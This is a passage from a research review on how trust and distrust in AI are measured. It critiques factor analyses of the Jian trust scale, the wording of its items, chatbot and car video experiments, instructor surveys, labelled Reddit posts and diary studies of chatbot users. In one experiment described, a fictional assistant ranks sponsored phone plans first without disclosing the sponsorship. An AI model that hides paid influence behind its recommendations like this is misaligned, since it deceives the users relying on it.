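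Dimoka associated trust with activity in the caudate nucleus, the putamen, the anterior paracingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, and distrust with activity in the amygdala and the insular cortex. Scharowski and Perrig link the trust areas to reward, prediction and uncertainty, and the distrust areas to intense emotion and fear of loss. This fits Luhmann's view that distrust is more emotional than trust. Distrust also seems to have predicted behaviour better. Moody and colleagues report that only the dimensions of distrust significantly predicted price premiums, the extra amount buyers would pay a particular seller.

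Dimoka argues that the different brain areas help explain why trust and distrust are distinct constructs. But one scale can depend on more than one biological system. The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, although temperature is a single scale. Similarly, one part of the brain could respond more as a seller looks better and another as the seller looks worse, even if the buyer forms one overall attitude.

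The wording of the statements may also have affected the results. Several of the distrust statements contained words like "worried", "harmful" and "fraudulent", which could cause an emotional response whatever a participant thinks of the seller. Showing the same statements with all four sellers helps only if the analysis compares sellers on the same statement. The sample of fifteen people was also small, and Dimoka's threshold for significance did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

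In a later scanning study with 29 participants, *Consumer Processing of Online Trust Signals*, Casado-Aranda, Dimoka and Sánchez-Fernández compared how the brain responds to seals of approval, rating systems and written assurances. They wanted to find out which type of signal people trust most, so the study was not a repeat of the 2010 experiment.

### Different causes and different effects

Dimoka also gave her questionnaire to a larger group and analysed 177 sets of answers. A factor analysis could separate trust from distrust, but the two overlapped heavily. Every trust statement correlated with the distrust factor at between −0.64 and −0.74. Even a clean separation would be weak evidence on its own that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and Perrig cite research showing that if only 10% of respondents answer carelessly, for instance by missing the negative wording of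 some statements, they can distort a factor analysis.

Experiments can give stronger evidence, and *The Same or Different?* (2022) reports one that used a trust game, in which players risk money on each other's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to experience either trusting or distrusting behaviour over several rounds, and measured trust and distrust before and after. The two measures were highly correlated, and the treatment changed them by similar amounts. They concluded that trust and distrust form a single scale, and suggested that measuring trust alone may be enough.

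This is good evidence that some experiences change both attitudes together. It is less informative about whether anything can change them separately, because trusting and distrusting behaviour are opposites. Ou and Sia's results suggest a different test, in which a shop could give some visitors better customer service and introduce technical faults for others. If the service raised trust much more than it lowered distrust, and the faults raised distrust much more than they lowered trust, both results would be hard to explain with a single scale.

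The effects a study measures also matter. Benamati and colleagues measured people's intention to use a bank, and Moody and colleagues measured their willingness to trust a shop. The one-attitude and two-attitude models both predict that trust will raise these and distrust will lower them. Finding that trust or distrust has the larger effect does little to decide between the models, especially since trust had the larger effect in the banking study and distrust did in Dimoka's.

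Checking would be a more useful outcome to measure. Moody and colleagues cite *The Value of Distrust*, a 2008 paper by the psychologists Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, to support the idea that signs of danger make people want more certainty and so go through information more systematically. This could lead them to trust more in the end. A shopper who doubts a seller, looks him up and finds a real address and years of good reviews may buy with more confidence than if she had never doubted him. Consistent with this, Moody and colleagues found that ambivalence slightly increased students' willingness to trust the seller.

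Suspicion helps this shopper because she can look up the seller and find accurate information. If she couldn't check, she would probably give up a good purchase. If nearly all sellers were honest, she would waste time on checks that rarely found a problem.

If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, trust might mainly affect how much people buy from a seller, while distrust might mainly affect how carefully they check before buying, even among people who trust the seller equally.

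## What questionnaires about AI show

Most researchers who measure trust in AI use questionnaires. A 2022 review by Ueno and co-authors, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, put the share at 89% of publications and found that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured and reported distrust. The 6% figure is surprisingly low, because the popular questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury includes distrust items. Many researchers have probably reversed the answers to these items and averaged them into a trust score. Doing so loses information if the distrust items measure something that the trust items do not, and researchers have mainly used factor analysis to test whether they do.

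### How factor analysis works

If people who call a chatbot reliable also tend to call it dependable, a factor analysis treats both answers as effects of one underlying attitude, or factor. Each questionnaire item has a loading, which measures how closely the answers to it follow the factor. If a single factor accounts for the correlations among all the items, the correlation between any two should equal the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If the two items belong to different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors. If the factors correlate at 0.5, the same two items should correlate at 0.28.

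In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher lets the correlations suggest how many factors there are. In a confirmatory one, she decides in advance which items belong to which factor, and then checks how well the predicted correlations match the real ones. Researchers use several measures of fit for this:

- Chi-squared adds up the mismatches. In a large sample, even trivial mismatches make it statistically significant.
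- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) adjusts for sample size and for how complicated the model is. Lower is better.
- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between a predicted and an actual correlation.
- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which no items correlate at all. A perfect model scores 1.

By a common rule of thumb, a model fits the data well if its RMSEA is below .06, its SRMR is .08 or less and its CFI is at least .95.

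A two-factor model always fits at least as well as a one-factor model, because the one-factor model is the special case in which the two factors correlate perfectly. A better fit is therefore expected, so the evidence for two factors depends on how much better the fit is and how far the correlation between the factors is from perfect.

### A scale built from words

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) set out to test the assumption, built into earlier questionnaires, that trust and distrust are opposites. Seven students of linguistics or English helped them compile a list of 96 words related to trust. The researchers left out words such as "assertion", which some of the students linked positively to trust and others negatively. Another 120 people then rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust.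 Each person rated the words for only one of the two, and thought of either trust in general, trust between people or trust in automated systems.

Jian and colleagues then found that, across the 96 words, average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at −.96 for trust in general and at −.95 for the other two kinds. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. After another experiment on how similar the words were to each other, they sorted the words into clusters and wrote twelve statements. The first five, such as "The system is deceptive", concern distrust, and the other seven, such as "I am confident in the system", concern trust.

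Scharowski and colleagues contrast these correlations with a much weaker one in their own data, but the results are not comparable. Jian and colleagues measured whether the words "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings. People would probably also rate "affection" as close to love and far from hate, and "contempt" as the reverse, even though many people both love and hate a brother. Since nobody in Jian and colleagues' experiment rated an actual system, the results could not show whether anyone both trusts and distrusts one.

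Jian and colleagues also did not report how they turned the words into the scale's statements, as expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, point out. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements before publication.

### Re-analyses that found two factors

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss tested the finished scale in 2008. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three rounds, according to *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024). A model with two correlated factors fitted their answers best. In 2023, Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann also found two factors in answers about an AI system that valued real estate, although Scharowski and colleagues note that this system always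 behaved well.

Wright and colleagues pooled 503 questionnaires completed by 91 people in six US Army experiments, in which participants worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. In an exploratory analysis, the five distrust items again loaded on one factor and the seven trust items on another. If the distrust answers were not reverse-scored, the two factors would correlate at −.56 across all the questionnaires, and at −.69 using only each person's first.

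Before the analysis, Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires that gave the same answer to all twelve items or contained contradictory answers, meaning that at least three of the five distrust answers matched at least four of the seven trust answers. These rules are a sensible way to catch careless respondents, but they would also exclude someone who agreed equally with every item because she both trusts and distrusts her chatbot. The remaining data therefore cannot show how many people hold both attitudes.

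Wright and colleagues then scored trust and distrust separately for one of the experiments, in which twenty people worked with four versions of an agent. The combined score was significantly lower for the fourth version than for the second and third. With separate scores, the drop in trust from the third version to the fourth was only marginally significant, and distrust did not differ significantly between any of the versions. One would expect this if both halves of the scale measured the same attitude, because each half has fewer items and so measures it less precisely.

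They take the different changes in trust and distrust from version to version as evidence for separate scores. But trust was highest where distrust was lowest and lowest where distrust was highest, as a single scale would predict. More interestingly, people's trust correlated with how reliable they thought the agent was in all four versions, while their distrust did so in only one. This fits Sitkin and Roth's proposal that trust depends on reliability and distrust on values. With twenty people, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about .44 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link between reliability and distrust.

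### One score despite two factors

Researchers who find two factors need not use two scores. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), 270 Americans read a short story in which a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a diagnostic app performed well or badly. Their answers to the Jian scale formed two factors, but the fourth item, about being wary of the system, loaded on both, at .40 and .48. This fits poorly with the two-dimensional model, because wariness is supposed to be typical of distrust.

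Another 270 people read about systems that were honest or dishonest. McGrath and colleagues report that a two-factor model of the participants' answers had a CFI of .96 and an RMSEA of .09, but they report no one-factor model for comparison. They nevertheless recommend a single trust score, mainly because the twelve items are highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of .94. Alpha estimates how free a score is of random error, and its maximum is 1.

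A high alpha is weak evidence for a single attitude, because alpha rises with the number of items. Suppose a scale has two groups of six items, and items correlate at .7 within each group and at .4 between groups. The two underlying factors would correlate at only .4/.7, or about .57. But the average correlation among all twelve items would be about .54, and alpha would be .93.

A shortened version of the scale gives a better argument for using one score. McGrath and colleagues kept only three items, which say that the user is confident in the assistant, that it is reliable and that the user can trust it. In one experiment, some participants read about an assistant that had put sponsored phone plans at the top of its list without disclosing the sponsorship. The three trust items detected the effect of this dishonesty, and predicted people's intention to use the assistant at least as well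 as all twelve items did. The distrust items therefore seem unnecessary for predicting whether people will use a system. Distrust should matter more for whether people check the assistant's recommendations, which the experiment did not measure.

### Good and bad chatbots and cars

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test of the Jian scale for AI, with 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the scale after each video, with "AI" in place of "system", which gave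 2,970 responses.

A confirmatory factor analysis of all the responses together clearly favoured two factors:

| Measure | Good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Lower is better | 2,857 | 1,257 |
| RMSEA | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | At least .95 | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model underestimates how strongly the distrust items correlate with each other. In that model, the items about the AI being deceptive and about being suspicious of it have loadings of .59 and .66, which predict a correlation of about .39. In the two-factor model, their loadings are .74 and .82, which predict a correlation of about .61.

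The two-factor model still does not fit well by every measure, since its RMSEA is well above .06. Some of the misfit may come from near-duplicate items. In Wright and colleagues' data, for example, answers about whether the system was dependable and whether it was reliable correlated at .90. The item about familiarity with the system also fits poorly with the rest, and people can be familiar with a system they distrust.

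Scharowski and colleagues' trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70. Random error in either score pulls a correlation towards zero, and researchers can correct for this if they know how reliable the scores are. The reliabilities here were .94 for trust and .88 for distrust, so the corrected correlation is

−.70 / √(.94 × .88) ≈ −.77

Random error therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between −.70 and the −1 that exact opposites would produce.

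There is no agreed point at which two factors become distinct, but one common test checks whether each factor shares more variation with its own items than with the other factor. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) gives an example from another trust questionnaire, in which the benevolence and integrity factors failed the test because they correlated at .966. The researchers therefore dropped the model that separated them. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the distrust factor explains on average 60% of the variation in answers to its five items, and the trust factor 73% for its seven. The two factors narrowly pass the test, because a correlation of −.77 means that they share about 59% of their variation (.77 squared), just under the distrust factor's 60%.

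### What moved the two scores

The average scores for each video point towards a single scale:

| Video | Trust | Distrust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 | 6.88 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 | 6.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 | 7.00 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 | 7.01 |

The sum of the trust and distrust scores stayed almost the same, because one rose by about as much as the other fell. Trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the cars, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05 points.

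As in the earlier trust-game experiment, participants saw opposite kinds of behaviour, so something else might still move the two scores separately. The two bad videos allow a slightly more demanding comparison. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the risk at 89 for the bad car and 46 for the bad chatbot, and they reported more negative emotions after watching the car. If distrust grows out of fear, as Lewicki and colleagues' 1998 model suggests, people should have distrusted the car much more, but their distrust of it was only 0.14 points higher.

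Pooling good and bad systems also makes trust and distrust look more like opposites, because people tend to trust the good systems and distrust the bad ones. Differences between the videos account for nearly two-thirds of the relationship between the two scores. Among people who watched the same video, those who trust the AI more still tend to distrust it less, with an estimated average correlation of about −.46. Correcting for random error makes this roughly −.55, if that error is the same size for every video. These estimates come from the overall correlation and the averages and standard deviations for each video.

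This is considerably further from −1, so the pooled figure of −.70 makes trust and distrust look more like opposites than they are among people judging one system. But some of the weakening comes from the lower limit of the trust scale. Average trust in the bad chatbot was 2.00 on a scale that starts at 1, so many people must have been at or near the bottom. Two people who both give the lowest possible trust score can still differ in distrust, which weakens the correlation even if the two attitudes are one.

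### Different emotions

Luhmann held that trust and distrust go with different emotions, as did Lewicki and colleagues. To test this, Scharowski and colleagues gave participants a standard questionnaire with ten positive emotions, such as enthusiasm, and ten negative ones. Positive emotions correlated at .41 with trust but only at −.17 with distrust. Negative emotions correlated at .46 with distrust and at −.32 with trust. If trust and distrust scores were mirror images, the two correlations in each pair would differ only in sign. Scharowski and colleagues take the differences in size as further evidence that trust and distrust are distinct.

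However, if some people tend to rate any statement highly, all four scores would rise and fall together. Suppose the true correlations with positive emotions were .29 for trust and −.29 for distrust, and this tendency added .12 to each. The result would be .41 and −.17, as in the data. Similarly, if the true correlations with negative emotions were −.39 for trust and .39 for distrust, adding .07 to each would give −.32 and .46.

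### Whether negative statements form their own factor anyway

The same problem affects the factor analysis. All five distrust items in the Jian scale are unfavourable to the system, and all seven trust items are favourable or neutral. If people respond differently to unfavourable statements in general, the distrust items will form their own factor whatever they are about.

Scharowski and Perrig explain that the System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, also splits into two factors, one for its positive items and one for its negative items. Lewis and Sauro recommended still treating it as a measure of one thing, because no theory treats usability and lack of usability as separate qualities. Even careful respondents may misinterpret negatively worded items. The Jian scale may have other quirks too, since Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive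 bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original version skews answers towards positive ratings.

A small habit would be enough to explain Scharowski and colleagues' correlations. Suppose that trust and distrust are exact opposites, but that people also differ in how high they rate statements generally. The attitude pushes the two scores apart, and the habit pushes them in the same direction. If A is the variance of the attitude and H the variance of the habit, the correlation between the two scores is

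(H − A) / (H + A)

For this to equal −.77, H has to be about 13% of A. Given how much the scores varied in this study, the habit would have a standard deviation of a little under 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. The same habit would produce the correlation of about −.55 within each video, because people who have watched the same video differ less in their attitude to it. One attitude and a modest habit could therefore produce the same correlations as two attitudes, although this doesn't show that participants had such a habit.

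The items seem to group by whether they are favourable to the system rather than by topic. Both the two-dimensional model and the wording objection predict this. Topic could also separate the two factors, since "deceptive" and "underhanded" are about honesty, while "reliable" and "dependable" are about performance. If it did, though, answers to the trust half's item about integrity should mirror the answers about deception. In Wright and colleagues' 503 questionnaires, integrity correlated at .80 with reliability but only .37 with reverse-scored deception. When each person counted once, the figures were .80 and .57.

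Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the objection. They reply that trust differs from usability because there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that researchers must settle an attitude's structure more by theory than by statistics. McGrath and colleagues also could not rule out an effect of the reversed items, but they kept one score. The reply is a fair reason to keep an open mind, but it weakens the factor analysis as evidence. If researchers need the two-dimensional theory to interpret the two factors as trust and distrust, they cannot also use those factors to support the theory against someone who rejects it.

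### How researchers could tell the difference

Researchers could separate the attitude from the wording by writing favourable and unfavourable statements for both trust and distrust. For example:

| | Favourable to the AI | Unfavourable to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | I am confident in the AI. | I am not confident in the AI. |
| Distrust | I am not suspicious of the AI. | I am suspicious of the AI. |

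The Jian scale has only favourable trust items and unfavourable distrust items (the top left and bottom right cells). In a questionnaire with all four kinds of item, the answers should group by row if trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and by column if the grouping comes from the wording. The unfavourable trust items would need careful writing. Scharowski and Perrig mention "The AI-system is unreliable" as a possible reversal of a trust item, but people who consider trust and distrust separate could call it a distrust item, because it expresses a confident negative expectation. "I am not confident in the AI" is better, because someone with no opinion could also agree with it.

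A statistical alternative is to add a factor for wording, on which every unfavourable statement loads. This will not work with the Jian scale alone, because its only unfavourable items are the distrust items, so the wording and distrust factors would be the same. The researcher would have to include unfavourable statements about something unrelated, such as the participant's washing machine. If people who agree with those also tend to agree that the AI is deceptive, she can estimate the tendency to agree with unfavourable statements and subtract it.

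Running the factor analysis separately for each system would also help. Scharowski and colleagues compared the individual items across the four videos, found no substantial differences, and pooled everything for the main analysis. Separate analyses would show whether two factors are equally necessary for good and bad systems. They would not remove a habit of giving high ratings, so researchers would need to combine them with one of the other two methods. All the re-analyses above used the twelve original statements with at most small changes, so they could not include the reversed items that the first method requires.

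### A newer scale for generative AI

Sun, Liu and colleagues developed a questionnaire specifically for systems such as ChatGPT, which people may treat as companions as well as tools. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they started with 72 statements from older scales and interviews, and tried them out on 1,546 people in China and the United States. They kept 22 statements and tested these on another 1,426 people. The answers formed four factors:

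- Competence trust, for example that the AI is reliable.
- Affective trust, for example that the AI is a close friend.
- Benevolence and integrity, for example that the AI would not knowingly hurt the user's organisation.
- Perceived risk, for example that the AI is deceptive.

The model fitted well, with a CFI of .956 and an RMSEA of .055. Sun and colleagues interpret perceived risk as distrust and conclude that trust and distrust are separate.

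Four of the five perceived-risk items come from the distrust half of the Jian scale, and the fifth says that interacting with AI is risky. These five are the only unfavourable statements among the 22, so the wording objection applies here too. Several benevolence items contain the word "not", for example that the AI would not criticise the user in front of others, but they did not group with the perceived-risk items. This suggests that people overlooking a "not" is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though they may still have reacted differently to unfavourable statements.

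Even if we take the factors at face value, perceived risk is no more separate from competence trust than affective trust is. Ignoring the sign, perceived risk correlated with competence trust at .60, and affective trust correlated with it at .59. If a correlation of that size is weak enough to make distrust a separate attitude from trust, then liking an AI as a friend and believing that it works are also separate attitudes, and two dimensions are not enough.

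Sun and colleagues also sorted the second group of people into profiles. Their method, latent profile analysis, looks for groups of people with similar patterns of scores, whereas factor analysis looks for groups of items. They settled on six profiles:

| Profile | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High on every kind of trust, low perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Moderate on everything |
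| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Middling competence trust, low on the other kinds |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High competence trust, little affection, low perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust, high perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High on every kind of trust, high perceived risk |

By a rough count from the profiles, a single scale from distrust to trust is enough to describe 89% of the sample: the low-risk trusters, moderate trusters, rational trusters and full-spectrum distrusters. Sun and colleagues think the uncertain distrusters are low on both trust and distrust because they do not know the technology well, which would put them in one of the four combinations from the 1998 model. But a single scale could also place them in its neutral middle.

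Only the high-risk trusters clearly combine high trust with high distrust. There are about 53 of them, few enough that careless answers or a habit of agreeing could account for many. Sun and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks and found similar profiles in their first survey, but people who tend to agree with everything would turn up in both surveys.

Compared with moderate trusters, the high-risk trusters used AI more often for emotional support and rated their own AI skills more highly. A tendency to give high ratings to everything could explain both differences. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that someone may trust a chatbot's emotional support while suspecting the commercial motives behind it. In that case, one scale from distrust to trust would be enough for each aspect of the chatbot. The scores cannot show whether this interpretation is right, because the perceived-risk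 items do not identify who or what the person is suspicious of.

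## What AI users say: surveys, interviews and online posts

A questionnaire score can show that someone agreed with both trusting and suspicious statements about a chatbot, as the high-risk trusters in Sun and colleagues' profiles did, but it can't show what that person had in mind. Interviews, online posts and surveys with room for comments give a better idea. Many people in these sources rely on AI or praise it while also worrying about it, but the praise and the worry are usually about different things.

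### Instructors who expect benefits and harms

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors*, surveyed instructors at one US university in March 2024. About 1,000 received an invitation and 178 completed the survey. They rated twelve statements about generative AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In shortened form, the statements were:

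| Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|
| It can make instructors more efficient. | It threatens my students' mental health. |
| It lets me personalise learning. | It may misinform my students. |
| It can improve results, so I need to change how I teach. | Students' skills decline if they use it a lot. |
| I am excited to use it in my courses. | I am concerned about its accuracy. |
| Curricula need to change to make use of it. | It restricts students' creativity. |
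| It improves students' problem-solving. | It makes students less inclined to solve problems themselves. |

In a factor analysis, the six trust statements loaded on one factor and the six distrust statements on another, and the two sets were negatively correlated. Lyu and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are related but distinct, and may coexist.

However, the trust statements are about benefits and the distrust statements are mostly about harms. Only two of the twelve, on misinformation and accuracy, are about whether the AI's output is correct, and both count towards distrust. Some of the other distrust statements could be true even of a chatbot that always gave the right answer, since students might then be even less inclined to solve problems themselves. An instructor can therefore agree that AI saves her time and that it makes her students lazy without having opposing attitudes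 to the same quality.

The statement about improving problem-solving is the only trust statement with a near-opposite in the other column. It had the weakest loading on the trust factor, at .72, while the other five ranged from .81 to .89. This fits the idea that the statements' topics partly explain why there are two factors. But it still grouped with the other favourable statements, so topic is probably not the whole explanation. As with the Jian scale, people may also have responded differently to favourable and unfavourable statements in general.

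To look for people who hold both attitudes, Lyu and colleagues divided the instructors at the median trust score and at the median distrust score, which gave four groups. Some instructors were above both medians. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a median split produces such a group even if trust and distrust are exact opposites. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution and correlate at *r*, the share of people above both medians is

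1/4 + arcsin(*r*) / 2π

Lyu and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .92 for trust and .86 for distrust. With those reliabilities, the two scores would correlate at about −.89 if trust and distrust were exact opposites and the only measurement error were random. About 7.5% of the instructors, or 13 of the 178, would still score above the median on both scales.

"High trust" here also means only higher than the typical respondent's. Average trust ranged from 2.62 among instructors who taught only undergraduates to 3.39 among those who taught both undergraduates and graduates, so the line between high and low trust was probably close to the neutral score of 3. Very few instructors had low distrust scores, so some in the "low distrust" groups may have been fairly distrustful.

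Familiarity with generative AI differed significantly between the groups. It was higher in the two high-trust groups, lowest among instructors low on both trust and distrust, and in between among those with low trust and high distrust, who averaged 3.86 compared with 3.96 for the whole sample. This fits Lewicki and colleagues' idea that people start with little of either attitude and develop both through experience, although a single scale from distrust to trust, with a neutral middle, would also explain why the least familiar instructors had no strong view. Lyu and colleagues suggest that building trust may help instructors become familiar with AI. It seems at least as likely that people come to trust a tool by learning what it can do, or that enthusiasts read more about it, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations.

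The instructors' comments better show what the mixture consists of. One instructor in the high-trust, high-distrust group had asked ChatGPT to collate census data for a class, checked a sample of its answers, and found that it did well on simple questions. The same instructor worried that some students would pass off its work as their own, and that struggling students would suffer most from misusing it. Another in this group feared that the efficiencies AI creates would let administrators put more students in each class, a fear that assumes the tool works well.

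People with low distrust also described checking AI output. An instructor in the high-trust, low-distrust group described students who used AI to summarise thousands of reports and also summarised some by hand to see how well the AI was working. A researcher who took checking as a sign of distrust would have misclassified this instructor, though the "low distrust" label is relative.

### Trust and distrust on Reddit

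For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) collected 230,576 posts about generative AI that appeared on 39 Reddit forums between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2025. The researchers paid people to label 2,690 of the posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. Five people read each of these posts, and the researchers kept the 2,227 on which at least three agreed. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to label the full collection.

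The model labelled 31% of posts as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that trust modestly outweighs distrust. However, distrust was more common among the posts that people labelled (44%, compared with 36% for trust). Trust's small lead may therefore depend on the model or on how the researchers drew the sample.

The most common reason for either attitude was personal experience of using AI. Distrusting posts referred to the companies responsible more often than trusting posts did, and to general perceptions of AI less often. The labellers also recorded which qualities each post was about. Most of them chose competence for 747 posts, reliability for 611, unreliability for 689 and incompetence for 563, but malevolence for only 60 and opaqueness for 114. People on Reddit who trusted AI and people who distrusted it were therefore mostly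 discussing whether it works. In Seckler and Heinz's study, by contrast, distrusted websites scored lower for honesty and benevolence than for competence. The Reddit result also makes a single scale more plausible for chatbots, because trust and distrust are easier to place on one scale if they are about the same quality.

The figure of 1% for posts expressing both attitudes is almost certainly too low. In a test on posts that people had already labelled, GPT-5.1 found 91% of the distrusting posts and 80% of the trusting ones, but only 15% of those labelled "both". Half of the posts that it labelled "both" really belonged there. If these rates hold for the whole collection, the true share is about

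1.3% × 0.50 / 0.15 ≈ 4.3%

This is a rough estimate, because the test included only about 13 such posts, and the model found two of them. The human labels give a similar figure, 67 of 2,227, or 3%. That figure may also be too low, since a reader who notices only one side of a mixed post will label it as trust or distrust. Mixed posts were therefore probably overrepresented among the 463 that the researchers discarded because the labelers did not agree.

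Some posts in this small category are not clearly ambivalent. In one, a user writes that ChatGPT generally gives coherent, humanlike answers but can make mistakes when it lacks context. Someone with a single, moderately favourable opinion could have written that. In another post, which is closer to what the two-dimensional model describes, a user wonders whether most of ChatGPT's answers are wrong and people have overlooked this because its speed amazes them.

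Mixed attitudes could be common even though mixed posts are rare, because few people describe their whole view of a product when they complain about it. In one post labelled as distrust, a user complains that GPT-4 no longer follows simple prompts that had always worked. The user had evidently found it dependable until then, and may have kept using it for other things.

### Mixed groups and mixed feelings

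Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that trust and distrust coexist in discussions of generative AI, but the same people may not hold both attitudes. A forum divided equally between fans and critics would produce the same totals as one full of ambivalent people. The study's results suggest some division of this kind. Posts by software developers, academics and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while those by AI ethicists and journalists expressed more distrust.

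*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analysed 17,012 reviews of six chatbot apps. Claude, made by Anthropic, had the highest share of negative reviews, at 47.7%, but also a core of very enthusiastic ones. Some users probably love Claude while others are annoyed with it, but the totals alone could also suggest that individual users have mixed feelings. Negative reviews are also a poor measure of distrust. Of the reviews about advertising, 91% were negative, as were 89% of those about logging in, but a user annoyed by either may still believe what the chatbot tells her.

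Totals for trust and distrust can also combine attitudes expressed at different times. On Reddit, trust rose in mid-2023 after the release of GPT-4 and Llama 2, and distrust rose around an OpenAI event late that year. A user who went from trust to distrust over that period would have added to both totals without ever holding both attitudes at once.

If the same people answer two questions, however, the totals limit how many could have given both answers. When a share *p* agree with one statement and a share *q* with another, the overlap is at least *p* + *q* − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of the two shares. Suppose each Reddit post came from a different person and mentioned any trust or distrust that person had in AI, so that 31% of these people trust AI and 26% distrust it. The share who both trust and distrust it could then be anywhere from 0% to 26%.

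The limits on how many people hold both views are more useful when the percentages are large. According to Northern Illinois University, 61% of faculty think AI will enhance or customise learning, and 90% think it will reduce students' critical thinking. The figures probably come from a survey of 1,057 US faculty that the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University published in January 2026. Solutions Review, a trade publication, reports the same 90% for that survey. If the same people answered both questions, at least 51% of them expect both effects, so they can't be divided into one group that expects only the benefit and another that expects only the harm.

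Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Since 54% were not willing to trust it, at least 20% must have used AI regularly without being willing to trust it:

| Survey | First answer | Second answer | Share giving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US faculty | 61% expect AI to enhance or customise learning | 90% expect weaker critical thinking | 51% to 61% |
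| 47 countries | 66% use AI regularly | 54% are not willing to trust it | 20% to 54% |

The second row is good evidence that many people rely on AI without trusting it, but not that they distrust it. Some may have no firm opinion, like Albert with his roofer, and others may have to use it at work.

These limits apply only when both answers come from the same sample. Solutions Review also reports a 2026 Digital Education Council survey with 45,398 responses from students and faculty in 35 countries. The share of faculty in the United States and Canada who intended to use AI in their teaching fell from 76% to 67% within a year. If these instructors held the same views as those in the January survey, at least 57% would both plan to use AI and expect it to weaken critical thinking. But the two surveys reached different people, and those who answer a survey about AI may differ from those who ignore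 it.

### People who rely on a chatbot they doubt

Interviews can show how a person combines reliance with doubt. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, the participants filled in a diary after these conversations, then gave interviews. Most also shared chat transcripts.

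All 24 participants said that the chatbots gave them useful information suited to their situation, and 22 reported feeling better during or after conversations. Thirteen also worried about misleading or inappropriate responses, so they must have both valued the chatbots' advice and doubted it. This is closer to trusting and distrusting the same thing than the views of the instructors, who valued AI for saving time but worried about students using it to cheat.

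Even so, a single scale from distrust to trust may be enough to describe many of these users. Someone who expects most advice to be good should also expect some of it to be bad, just as the user who expects eighteen of twenty references to be genuine should expect two to be fake. One participant did "not 100% trust" the chatbot's responses. In *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects* (2024), a student used almost the same phrase about AI-generated code. The student first tests the code in a separate copy of the group's project to see whether it conflicts with anything else. Both people describe trust as an amount that can fall short of 100%, as the one-dimensional model does. However, everyday phrases are weak evidence about how attitudes work.

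Another participant in Volpato and colleagues' study, whom they call Xiam, rejected the choice between trusting and distrusting, and described the AI's answers as valuable data points to weigh with others. On a single scale, Xiam would probably score in the middle, like the journalist who has had both good stories and lies from the same politician. That score would not show that Xiam used the chatbot almost every day and felt that some versions of Claude really cared about people.

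The participants mostly dealt with their doubts by judging the responses themselves. In the interviews, 21 stressed that they controlled the conversation, for example by deciding what to ask and what to accept. Eleven said their trust had grown because they had confirmed the information, in some cases by checking the chatbot's sources or comparing its advice with a doctor's. But the study included only people who used chatbots every week, so it could not show how often doubt leads people to stop using them or never start.

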